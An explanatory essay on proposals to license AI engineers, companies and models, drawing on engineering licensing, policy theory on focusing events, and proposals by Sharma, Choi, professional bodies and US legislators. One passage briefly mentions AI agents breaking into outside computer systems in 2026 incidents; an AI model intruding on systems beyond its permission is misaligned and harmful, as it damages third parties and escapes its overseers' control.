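# Licensing AI Developers, and Whether an AI Accident Would Bring It About

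## Licensing, certification and the ways a law can hold someone answerable

Licensing AI would make it illegal to build or release the most advanced AI systems without permission from a public authority. Some lawyers, computer scientists and professional bodies want to license individuals, so that AI engineers would have to qualify for their work as doctors and civil engineers do. Others would license the companies that train AI models, or the models themselves. It is unclear whether it would take an accident to bring about such a law, and whether the law would then bind people, companies or models. AI has a short history, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as engineering, finance and road vehicles.

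### License, certification, registration and protected title

A license is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden. A nurse who treats patients without one breaks the law, however skilled they are. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, describes licensing as the most restrictive way to regulate an occupation, because it reserves both the job title and the work for license holders. The guide quotes the conditions under which Nebraska considers a license appropriate, none of which requires a past accident. The work must be able to seriously harm the public, practitioners must be too independent for close supervision, it must be possible to define the occupation's boundaries clearly in law, and the tasks must not be ones that ordinary people mostly do for themselves.

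Certification is a statement by a recognized body that a person, firm or product meets a standard. It is usually voluntary. An employer may prefer programmers who are certified in a vendor's database software, for example, but a programmer without the certificate can lawfully do the same job. In 2015, nearly 9% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations held a certification but no license, compared with about 3% of all employed people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016).

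Certification can also cover things other than people. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish the object of a certificate (a product, process, person or organization) from the certifier who issues it and the assessor who does the checking. A company sometimes acts as both certifier and assessor for its own product, which creates a conflict of interest. They also note that a scheme can fail by certifying something that does not meet its criteria, or by using criteria so badly chosen that meeting them does little good.

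Registration is entry on an official list. In its simplest form, as the National Governors Association describes it, a person gives the state their name, address and a description of their services, and needs no proof of training. Building contractors are the usual example. Other registers require an exam, and some laws call what is really a license a registration. North Dakota's engineering statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, for example, refers to engineers who hold a "certificate of registration".

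A protected title is a word or phrase that the law reserves for people who meet a standard. The trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance, in *Licensing, certification and registration*, quotes the licensing scholar Benjamin Shimberg on accountants: anyone may do accounting, but only people who have met the state's standards may call themselves Certified Public Accountants. (This simplifies a little, since states also reserve some work, notably audits, for them.)

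The labels "license" and "certification" are unreliable in practice, so the useful test is whether someone can lawfully do the work without the credential. A "certified nurse aide" cannot work in a US nursing facility without the certificate, so the certificate is a license. The same is true of the "certification" that many states require of schoolteachers. Requirements also differ by state. In 2016, a dietitian needed a state license in Florida but not in New Jersey.

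### Who can hold a license: the case of aviation

A single field can have many kinds of license holder, as aviation does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls most of its approvals "certificates", but they are licenses in the sense above wherever the law forbids flying, carrying passengers or selling aircraft without them. The FAA's *Licenses & Certificates* lists separate approvals for airmen (including pilots and mechanics), air carriers, repair stations and aircraft.

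The aircraft needs its own approval, separate from those held by the pilot as an individual and the airline as a firm. According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Before issuing one, the FAA reviews the proposed design and the methods for showing that it complies with the rules, conducts ground and flight tests, and evaluates the maintenance the aircraft will need. Federal law lets the agency delegate some of this work. Approval of the design does not establish that a factory can build it properly, so the manufacturer also applies for a production certificate, according to the FAA's *How it Works*.

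After a crash, the regulator can suspend or withdraw several kinds of approval, each held by a different party. The engineer who designed the failed part usually holds none of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that entry-level aerospace engineers need no license, though experienced ones may obtain one. By law, the company that applies for the type certificate must show that the design is safe. An aircraft can therefore be among the most closely regulated products in the world even though most of its designers have no personal license to lose. Anyone who proposes to "license AI" also has to choose who would hold the license.

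### How an American engineering license works

American states license individual engineers through state boards. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a template for state legislatures, the *Model Law* (2023). Under the template, no one may practice engineering, offer to practice it, or use a title suggesting that they are a professional engineer (PE) without a license or an exemption. States can depart from the template, and most do in one important respect.

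An applicant normally needs an accredited engineering degree, or an equivalent education, and then four years of progressively more responsible experience. A relevant master's degree cuts the four years to three. The applicant also takes two national exams, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on professional practice in a particular branch. The applicant must be of good character and supply five references acceptable to the board.

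All this establishes competence. A second set of rules determines who is answerable for a given piece of work. The central idea is responsible charge, which NCEES defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Unlicensed subordinates may do much of the work on a bridge, as long as they do not make the final designs or decisions and a licensed engineer verifies what they produce. That engineer then signs the work and stamps it with a seal showing the engineer's name, license number and state, so a building official or a court knows whom to ask. An engineer who seals drawings prepared outside the engineer's own responsible charge commits a disciplinary offense, even if the drawings are perfect. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* lists among its purposes to "fix responsibility for work done".

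The board handles enforcement. In the template, the governor appoints its members, most of them from the profession and some from the public who have never held a license. Anyone may file a written complaint. If the board or its investigating committee finds charges warranted and the parties do not settle, the board holds a hearing at which the engineer may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. The board can then vote by majority to reprimand or fine the engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the license, and the engineer can appeal to a court. The grounds for discipline include negligence, incompetence and taking on work outside one's area of competence. They do not require an injury, so a board can in principle act on a dangerous design before it hurts anyone, whereas a lawsuit for damages generally has to wait until harm has occurred.

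NCEES holds firms responsible as well as individual engineers. A firm that offers engineering services must hold a certificate of authorization and name a licensed managing agent who is responsible for its engineering work. Under a separate clause, the firm remains responsible for what its employees do, and being an employee does not relieve an engineer of responsibility.

Large parts of industry fall outside this system. Most state laws contain an industrial exemption, a clause that lets engineers employed by a company work on its products or plant without a license. The Texas act exempts a company's full-time staff, and other personnel under its direct supervision and control, when they work only on the research, design, production or servicing of products that the company manufactures. It also exempts reasonable modifications to company buildings that are closed to the general public.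 The act counts computer software, firmware, hardware and semiconductor devices as manufactured products, so a software company in Texas can have unlicensed employees design its products.

The Texas exemption does not protect anyone who offers engineering services to the public, and an employee who claims it while posing as a qualified engineer loses it for ten years. The act also lets the state board require, by rule, that a licensed engineer design and seal certain manufactured products that reach the public, if this is necessary for safety. After an accident, Texas could therefore extend personal responsibility to some products without a new statute.

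People in the field do not always agree on who is covered by the industry exemption. In the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014), the person asking for a ruling reported a widespread belief in South Texas that outside engineering firms could work without licensed engineers and seals when their clients were industrial companies. The wording of the act suggests that they could not, since a consulting firm offers its services to the public.

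The exemption has long been in dispute. In *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, counts exemptions of varying breadth in 53 US states and territories. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for abolishing them, on the ground that somebody in the chain of decisions should have a duty to put safety above every other consideration. An employee without a license has no such enforceable duty and, arguably, less standing to refuse a manager's order. A policy arm of the mechanical engineers' society ASME (2014) supported the exemption in a statement that the chemical engineers' institute endorsed. Its objection to abolishing the exemption was partly practical, and it offered to reconsider if the great majority of state boards made it easy to carry a license from one state to another, and if any state ending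 its exemption protected the jobs of engineers already in charge of work.

*NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017) reports the view that the clause began as a political concession to get industry to accept the first licensing laws. Golden, then NSPE's executive director, adds that the vast majority of engineers in industry and manufacturing get no encouragement to become PEs. NCEES's template contains no industrial exemption for individuals, but most legislatures have not followed it on this point.

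### How an accident becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how problems reach the top of a government's agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as three things that develop more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the public mood. A law becomes possible when all three come together. The opportunity is brief, and the people who use it are usually advocates who already had a solution and were waiting for a problem it could be attached to.

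An accident can make a problem impossible to ignore, but legislators still have to write a bill and assemble a majority. Thomas Birkland, who made Kingdon's loose idea of a "focusing event" measurable, defined it as an event that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get or what will come of it. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) suggests looking for effects over roughly the following two years, though some fade much sooner and others take far longer.

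Many disasters lead to no change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to create an opening for policy change, which comes more often after repeated experience with the same problem. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom lead to new law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause. By contrast, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even when a law passes, it may do little more than send extra money to existing programs.

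Birkland concludes that focusing events can help break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves. An accident could therefore relate to a law in three different ways, which popular histories tend not to distinguish.

An accident may cause a law, if nobody was seriously pursuing such a measure beforehand and the new rules address the failure that occurred. It may instead speed up a bill already drafted, by adding votes or urgency that the sponsors lacked; the *Exxon Valdez* spill looks closer to this. Or the law may have had other causes, and people cite the accident as the reason afterwards. Birkland's later work helps explain why this last pattern is common. A large disaster gradually becomes a symbol, and participants in a debate give it whatever meaning suits their aims. Professions also have an interest in licensing, since a license that protects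 the public also protects its holders from competition. Golden writes that deadly engineering failures were the "necessary catalyst" for licensing laws in some states. That may be true, but the statement doesn't identify the states or the failures, and it comes from an organization that campaigns for licensing.

Much of the evidence on whether an accident led to a law comes from dates. If a bill was in print before the accident, its basic idea cannot have come from the accident, though the accident may be why it passed. The content of the law also helps. If a boiler explodes because of bad maintenance and the legislature responds by licensing the people who design boilers, somebody probably had that measure ready. None of this is conclusive, since a legislature can have several motives, and a stalled bill might have passed a few years later anyway.

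Three things therefore matter in each case: what rules or bills existed before the accident, who pushed for the change, and whether the new duty fell on a person, a firm or a product. The push may come from victims' families, a regulator, the industry, or a profession that stands to gain from the change.

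## Proposals to license or certify individual AI engineers

The most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that AI systems do harm largely because the engineers who build them do not know how to do better or have employers who tell them not to. She gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One team took four weeks to build and deploy a tool that sixteen hospitals then used for 1,300 screenings a day. Researchers who tested 62 AI models for COVID patients found none of them fit for clinical use. If AI engineering were a profession, Sharma writes, basic errors in a life-or-death system would be malpractice, and engineers would hesitate to sell such tools to hospitals.

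### How Sharma's license would work

According to Sharma, a profession usually begins with universities setting up degree courses, then associations form and write codes of conduct, and a mandatory license comes last. AI is partway through the first step. Many leading universities teach it with broadly similar curricula, but few require courses in safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make those courses compulsory and have the profession accredit degree programs, as in medicine.

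Congress would then make it illegal to build commercial AI products without a license. States normally license professions in the US, but Sharma wants a single federal board because AI products cross state lines, and the federal government already licenses pilots, nuclear reactor operators and investment advisers. The board would include lay members to represent the public. Sharma also suggests giving it as many non-practicing members as practicing ones, so that working engineers could not run it for their own benefit.

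The board would first have to define AI engineering. Training a model would certainly count. Sharma would let the board decide whether collecting the training data or testing the finished model also counts, because a definition written into a statute would soon be out of date. The board might later create several tiers of license, much as medicine now has nurse practitioners who do work that only physicians used to do.

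Academic research and open-source projects would be exempt. Sharma reasons that these engineers are not building systems for public use, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practicing medicine. This distinction would be hard to maintain, because anyone can put an open-source model into a product, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before it sells anything. Sharma also imagines the profession forbidding the open release of highly capable models, in which case Meta could not force its employees to release one. The exemption would therefore have to cover academics and volunteers but not a company's paid staff.

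Licensed engineers would have to follow technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. To produce it, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing the literature, testing draft criteria in the field and opening them to public criticism. She calls the existing AI standards from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, "threadbare" by comparison.

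Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for privacy violations. The board would investigate and hold a hearing. Penalties would range from fines and compulsory training to a ban on certain kinds of work and, in the worst cases, loss of the license. Professions are often slow to punish their own members, so Sharma suggests giving enforcement to a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency.

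Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case, the jury decides only whether the defendant departed from accepted practice in the field, as described by expert witnesses. US courts have generally refused to apply this "customary care" standard to computer specialists, partly because they are not licensed, so Sharma's plan would allow malpractice suits that courts now generally reject. Professionals cannot use a contract to avoid malpractice liability to third parties, so a man arrested because of a faulty facial recognition system might be able to sue the engineer even though he never bought the software or agreed to its terms. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors keep notes,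 he would have a better chance of finding out what went wrong. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, so there would be money to compensate him.

The customary standard protects an engineer whose careful work turned out badly, which Sharma counts as one of the benefits to engineers. It would also protect an engineer who followed a poor but common practice, at least until the profession raised its standards. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt reports the criticism that existing law increases professionals' legal risk when they depart from custom, even if the new method is better. Insurance would usually pay the damages, so losing the license would probably be the penalty an engineer felt most.

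Sharma does not expect any of this to happen fast. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, Gosier (2026) asked her how the country could get there. This was in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems in a run of incidents. She replied that it was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses", and that engineers first needed places to meet, share information and build skills, because that was how professions developed. Three years earlier, in *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) had put the law at the start of the process. The two statements are compatible, since a law can be necessary without being enough, but the order matters if an accident prompts the law. Congress can pass a bill within weeks of a disaster, but a meaningful licensing exam would take longer because it would have to test people against standards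 that the field has barely begun to write.

### Why license people and not companies

Sharma wants to license individual engineers mainly because it would give them grounds to refuse an order. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if the doctor would have to compromise patient care and commit malpractice. Similarly, an engineer whose manager wants to skip safety checks before a launch could answer that the profession forbids it. In the October 2026 interview, Sharma described this as a chance to dissent without resigning. The employer would also have reason to back down, since it would be paying for the insurance and could itself be liable.

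She also expects a common profession to weaken companies' control over safety information. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques from colleagues for personal gain, and a US law prevents owners of patents on surgical procedures from enforcing them against medical professionals. AI companies, by contrast, are reluctant to share reports of harm their products have done to users. If the profession had to write common standards, its members would have a reason to demand those reports.

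Her third reason is that personal licenses would help competition. If the law licensed companies or models instead, she argues, talented people would gather in the few large firms that held a license. An engineer with a personal license could leave, start a rival business and show the credential to investors. This seems right, but Sharma offers no evidence on how large the effect would be, and a shortage of credentials is probably not what keeps new firms out. A lack of computing power is a more likely obstacle. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, noted in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that only a handful of organizations had enough of it to build the most advanced models. An engineer who left one of them would also lose the insurance it had paid for.

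The case for protecting engineers who refuse does not depend on Sharma's other claims, and European researchers had already made it in more detail. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a company building a tool to help choose job applicants. Its developers discover that the tool discriminates against minorities, and that removing the discrimination would make it perform less well. When they tell their managers, the managers show no interest and may threaten to replace them. Everyone might be better off if all developers refused to continue, but a developer who refuses alone loses their job and changes nothing, because somebody else will finish the work. The example generalizes from the experiences of developers who had approached the researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

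If every developer needed a license and had to follow a shared code to keep it, a company could not easily replace someone who refused to do unethical work with someone free to do it. Strümke and colleagues would require a license for all developers of medium- and high-risk systems, with national organizations keeping the registers and revoking licenses. They think this would help companies too. A firm that slows down to fix an ethical problem may lose business to one that doesn't, but no firm could gain that advantage if none could find people willing to do the unethical work.

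This argument works only if the code meets two conditions. It has to forbid the act clearly enough that an engineer can point to the rule, which is easier for a tool that breaks discrimination law than for a launch that seems a month too early. It also has to bind nearly everyone who could do the work, and a US license would not bind engineers in China. Sharma said in 2026 that laboratories there were producing comparably powerful models, which she gave as a reason the US would not slow down AI development without an international agreement. Strümke and colleagues concede that a professional code might do less than they hope, since nobody can test such a policy on whole societies in a controlled experiment.

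### Narrower licenses, a single signatory, and oaths

Other writers would license fewer people than Sharma. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) found it odd that societies license doctors and other professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment. Because AI developers vary so much, he suggested starting with those who build high-risk systems or work for the public sector, for instance on facial recognition for the police. This would be easier to introduce than a license for all commercial AI, but it might miss the developers of a general-purpose model, which has no single use when they train it and which someone else may later build into a police system.

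Mittelstadt listed four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: a common aim (the patient's health), a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and bodies that can hold people to account. A company that sells software for setting criminal sentences, by contrast, has no obvious duty to the defendant. He thought stronger professional sanctions were unlikely in the near term.

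*Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) proposed regulating a single role, the "AI Architect". An official body would accredit the architect, who would certify a product much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. Without the architect's signature, the company could not put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on the product. An architect who signed improperly could face discipline or a lawsuit, which would be a strong reason to refuse. But if the company could still sell the product without the stamp, the scheme would be a form of certification rather than licensing, and the architect's refusal would only prevent the company from using the label.

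The mildest proposals are oaths. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, drafted a "Hinton Oath" after watching her son's white coat ceremony at medical school, and named it for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She offers the text as a starting point in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025). Engineers who take the oath promise, among other things, not to build tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse, and to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. Strümke and colleagues describe a similar oath for "technologists", who would sign it publicly and receive a digital badge for their online profiles.

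An oath is easy to introduce and needs no legislation, but there is little reason to expect it to change behavior by itself. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a review which found that a code reduces unethical behavior only if the organization enforces it and makes it part of its culture. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can keep working. Doctors behave as they do partly because a medical board can end their careers, and the oaths for AI engineers include no such enforcement.

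### What the professional bodies want, and the certificates they offer

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), has about 70,000 members. In early 2024 its ethics group called for a license for every UK technologist in a high-stakes AI role. BCS (2024) presented this as a way to avoid a scandal like the one at the Post Office, which had prosecuted large numbers of its branch managers for fraud on the evidence of a faulty accounting system. Some went to prison, while senior officials knew the system had severe problems. According to the trade site UKAuthority, the group also wanted a public register and safe channels for whistleblowers, and reported that about 19% of IT professionals had faced an ethical challenge.

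The Post Office system was not AI, and BCS says it had long argued for registering IT professionals in the public sector. This looks like the pattern Kingdon described, in which advocates attach a solution they already have to a problem that has just caught public attention.

A year later, BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) made a narrower recommendation, that professional registration be a condition of every public-sector technology job, including jobs with contractors, beginning with senior staff. An unregistered engineer could still lawfully build AI for a private customer, so this would be a hiring rule for the state rather than a full license. In a YouGov poll of 2,202 UK adults in August 2025, 82% agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should have to be chartered or professionally registered. But when respondents were asked who should be responsible for high standards in IT,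 only half chose an independent professional body, and nearly as many chose the government. BCS commissioned the poll and runs a professional register, so it has an interest in the result.

A register can also do harm if people trust it too much. *How We Risk Learning the Wrong Lessons From the Horizon IT Scandal* (HackerNoon, 2024), written by a critic of BCS, claims that a BCS member used their professional status to persuade courts during the Post Office prosecutions, and that BCS failed to act. This is one campaigner's account on a site with little editorial standing, but the risk it describes is real enough, because a credential is meant to make people believe its holder.

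In the US, NSPE, which was campaigning against the industrial exemption well before the current AI boom, has gradually expanded its proposals for AI. NSPE (2021) recommended that NIST's guidance on AI risk provide for a licensed professional engineer, or someone else whom a reputable organization had qualified by education, examination and experience. According to NSPE's *AI Advances*, this person would have the authority to approve or reject an AI project. By September 2023, NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) covered everyone who designs, develops or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety. The current NSPE statement adds those who deploy such systems, and would hold all of them to the standards of professional engineering licensure.

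The words "direct impact on public safety" clearly cover software that controls a power grid, but they may not cover a chatbot or a coding agent, whose makers could say that any danger comes from how customers use it. State law would be another obstacle, since an industrial exemption like the one in Texas covers most AI engineers.

Engineers can already get credentials voluntarily. The British professional body IST runs registers for AI practitioners. Its Registered Practitioner grade typically suits people with a Level 5 qualification (roughly two years of higher education) and two or three years of relevant experience. Its Advanced Practitioner grade is for leaders, who must show expertise, strategic responsibility and ethical oversight. BCS offers more general credentials. Applicants for Registered IT Technician status provide evidence of their knowledge and competence against an industry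 standard, according to BCS's *Professional registrations brochure*, and Chartered IT Professionals must revalidate their status every three years. Employers and the public can use the BCS Register of Technology Professionals to look up members who have chosen to appear on it.

These schemes assess a person's career so far. They may help an employer choose between candidates, and BCS members also agree to a code of conduct. None of them makes a named person responsible for a particular model, as an engineer's seal makes the engineer responsible for a bridge. Someone who loses the credential can keep doing the same job.

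### Boundaries, standards and barriers to entry

It is unclear who counts as an AI engineer. Strümke and colleagues note that the work draws on many disciplines, and that some people who do it already belong to another profession while others belong to none. If the law required a license only for people with a certain job title, companies could avoid the requirement by changing the title.

In late 2023, Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman answered this in the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, with an idea from UK financial regulation, which covers people according to what they do rather than their job titles. They would regulate any "individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", which includes paid staff at non-profits. This deals with the problem of job titles, but somebody still has to define "develops". It might include a contractor who labels training images,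 a specialist who keeps the computers running, or a shop owner who adapts a free model to answer customers' emails. Sharma's proposal to let a board set the definition and change it later is probably the most practical answer, though Congress would be voting for a license without knowing how many people would need it.

Choi thought the small size of the field would help, since it is easier to draw a boundary around a small group. He cited a 2019 estimate of as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists worldwide, or up to 300,000 on a broader count. Those figures are now old, and the boundary gets harder to draw once people without engineering training can build software by describing what they want to an AI model.

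A more serious problem is that AI experts may not agree on what good practice is. Choi's article treats this most carefully. He asks a narrower question than Sharma does, which is what standard a court should apply when somebody sues the people who built an AI system. He would use the customary care standard for occupations where the work depends on judgment because the science is inexact, bad outcomes are likely even when practitioners are competent, and society needs the service enough to want the work to continue anyway. Medicine meets all three conditions, and Choi argued in earlier work that ordinary software development does too.

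Choi found AI a closer case. Much of the work of training a model is routine or follows established mathematics, but some important choices rest on trial and error, and engineers cannot fully explain why they work. Harmful outcomes are to be expected even from competent people. But in 2024 Choi doubted that society yet depended on AI the way it depends on doctors, lawyers or even ordinary software. Many leading figures in the field were also calling for it to slow down, and he wondered why the law should trust an occupation to govern itself when its leaders doubted that it could.

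For the time being, Choi therefore preferred strict liability, under which those responsible for an AI system would pay for the harm it caused even if they had been careful. American law treated flying in much the same way in the early twentieth century, when the science was immature and few people needed to fly. Choi expected courts to move away from strict liability as AI became part of ordinary life. Courts could then ask whether the defendant took reasonable care if experts agreed on basic standards, or defer to professional custom if experts still disagreed. He set no date for the change, but his argument that AI was not yet essential looks weaker now than it did in 2024.

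Sharma replies to Choi that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because a licensing board would force the field to write them. She adds that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work, and that a profession can forbid the worst practices, such as using data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz, long before it agrees on the best ones. This is persuasive for systems with one defined task, such as the COVID tools, but less so for the most advanced general-purpose models. For those, the important question may be whether a new model is safe to release at all, and a board's experts could easily disagree about that. Choi's strict liability has the advantage that courts need not settle such questions, but it mostly works after the harm and would not help an engineer who wanted to refuse an order.

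Licenses can also shut out competitors. Sharma accepts that this happens. Cosmetologists in the US need on average about ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. Her safeguards are the non-practicing board members, a well-funded and open disciplinary process, and antitrust enforcement against boards that restrict entry without good reason. She also warns against letting insurers dictate standards, as she thinks they have done in medicine. These measures would help with a board that abuses its power, but would do less for a talented programmer with no degree, whom an honest board might also have to turn away. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had seen the same debate about software engineers run for decades, had more general doubts. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, Schneier (2024) saw the appeal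 of Sharma's idea but wrote that it had never seemed feasible to him and that he was not sure it was now.

The remaining difficulty is that large teams build AI systems, often across several countries and disciplines. Mittelstadt points out that there may be no single person who fully understands such a system, and that a fault can rarely be traced to one person's action. Sharma answers with a case from civil engineering. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineer who had approved an unsafe change argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI profession could adopt the same rule.

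Requiring a licensed engineer to sign off on an AI system would settle whom to blame, which has some value. Whether it would be fair depends on how much power that engineer has. Mittelstadt recommended licensing but warned in the same article that focusing on individual wrongdoers can distract from organizations and business models that are unethical as a whole. Turner and Goodman want rules for companies as well as for people, and Strümke and colleagues make a similar point about legislation.

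### Who would seal a frontier model?

If Congress adopted Sharma's plan, whoever gave final approval for a company's new frontier model would be responsible for everything from the choice of training data to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

In American engineering practice, that person is expected to do more than sign. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* explains that the engineer in responsible charge takes an active part from conception to completion, and that reviewing documents others have already prepared is not enough. A chief scientist who reads a summary of the test results a week before release would not qualify, nor would the head of a safety team that first sees the model when it is finished. The best candidate is probably the person who led the training from the start, but that person may know little about how a contractor collected the data and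 may lack the power to delay the launch.

AI-written code makes the question harder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This does not by itself rule out responsible charge, because a licensed engineer may already leave much of the work to unlicensed subordinates. If the law treated Claude as a kind of subordinate, an engineer who decided what a program should do, chose the design and checked the outcome might still be in charge of it, but one who approved finished changes faster than anyone could read them would not be. The 90% figure does not show how many of the decisions the engineers made.

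Engineering bodies have already taken positions on licensed engineers' use of AI. ASCE (2024) states that AI cannot replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer, and the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, says that the engineer remains responsible however the firm uses AI. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors gives more practical guidance. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) tell engineers to record the data they put in, how they assessed the AI tool and how they validated the results, in a form that supports their claim to have been in responsible charge. An AI company could keep similar records, but they would be less convincing if the same model wrote the code, the tests and the test report.

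The behavior of a frontier model depends mainly on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts automatically, rather than on code that engineers write line by line. Choi found that AI engineers exercise most of their discretion before training, when they choose the learning method, the initial settings and the data, and that they often reuse other people's choices. An engineer could honestly seal those choices, along with the test plan and the decision to release. It would be much harder to certify that the model will behave safely, the way a structural engineer can certify that a beam will carry a given load. The seal could at most mean that competent people had followed the profession's standards and recorded what they found.

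Lovén (2026) describes this problem more generally in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, arguing that licensing has no way to express what a credential means when its holder did not produce the substance of the work. One of his suggestions is to make people strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Few engineers would sign for a frontier model on those terms unless their employer promised to cover the cost, which would shift most of the burden to the company. Another is to certify the workflow that people and AI systems use to produce work together. That seems better suited to AI-written code, but it would assess the process rather than the individual engineer.

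Haupt makes a similar point about professional discipline. The threat of losing a license can make a person more careful, but not a machine-learning system, and the more independently the system acts, the less sense it makes to discipline its programmers for what it does. Haupt thinks an AI system that gives professional advice without human supervision should itself need a license in advance.

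## Proposals to license AI companies and AI models

Licensing engineers prevents harm only if they are willing to refuse their employers. Other proposals would require companies to get permission, either once for the company itself, as an airline does, or for each new model, as a manufacturer does for each new type of aircraft.

### The licenses proposed in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful AI. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) quotes him as saying that the agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Altman suggested two ways to set the threshold. One was the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. The other, which he preferred, was what the model could do, such as manipulate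 people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation that September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework had no numerical threshold. Anyone can now download models more capable than GPT-4, so a law that used GPT-4 as the benchmark would cover many developers whom nobody had in mind in 2023.

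*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, suggested that licensing might become warranted if models began to pose severe enough risks to public safety. It distinguished two kinds of license. A company would need a deployment license to release a new model widely. It would need a development license before training one, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release. To get a development license, a company might have to show that it could protect its models from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each new training run. The deployment license would apply to a model, while most of these conditions for a development license concern how the company is run.

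None of these proposals became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but not to wait for approval. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program. Congress has not passed it. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

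### The problem of freely available models

The best-known objection to these licenses came from Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article and chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC administers more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, broadcasters gradually shed the public duties that came with their licenses but kept the protection from competition. He expected the same of large AI companies, for whom a license would be a "golden ticket" denied to others.

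Wheeler's second argument was that licensing would be hard to enforce. Even though radio spectrum is scarce, the FCC still has to send out vans with direction-finding equipment to look for pirate stations, one of which was a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. AI models are not scarce, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Wheeler therefore expected "pirate AI" to spread however strictly the government licensed the leading companies. He preferred a new agency that would enforce standards for the effects of all AI products, whoever made them.

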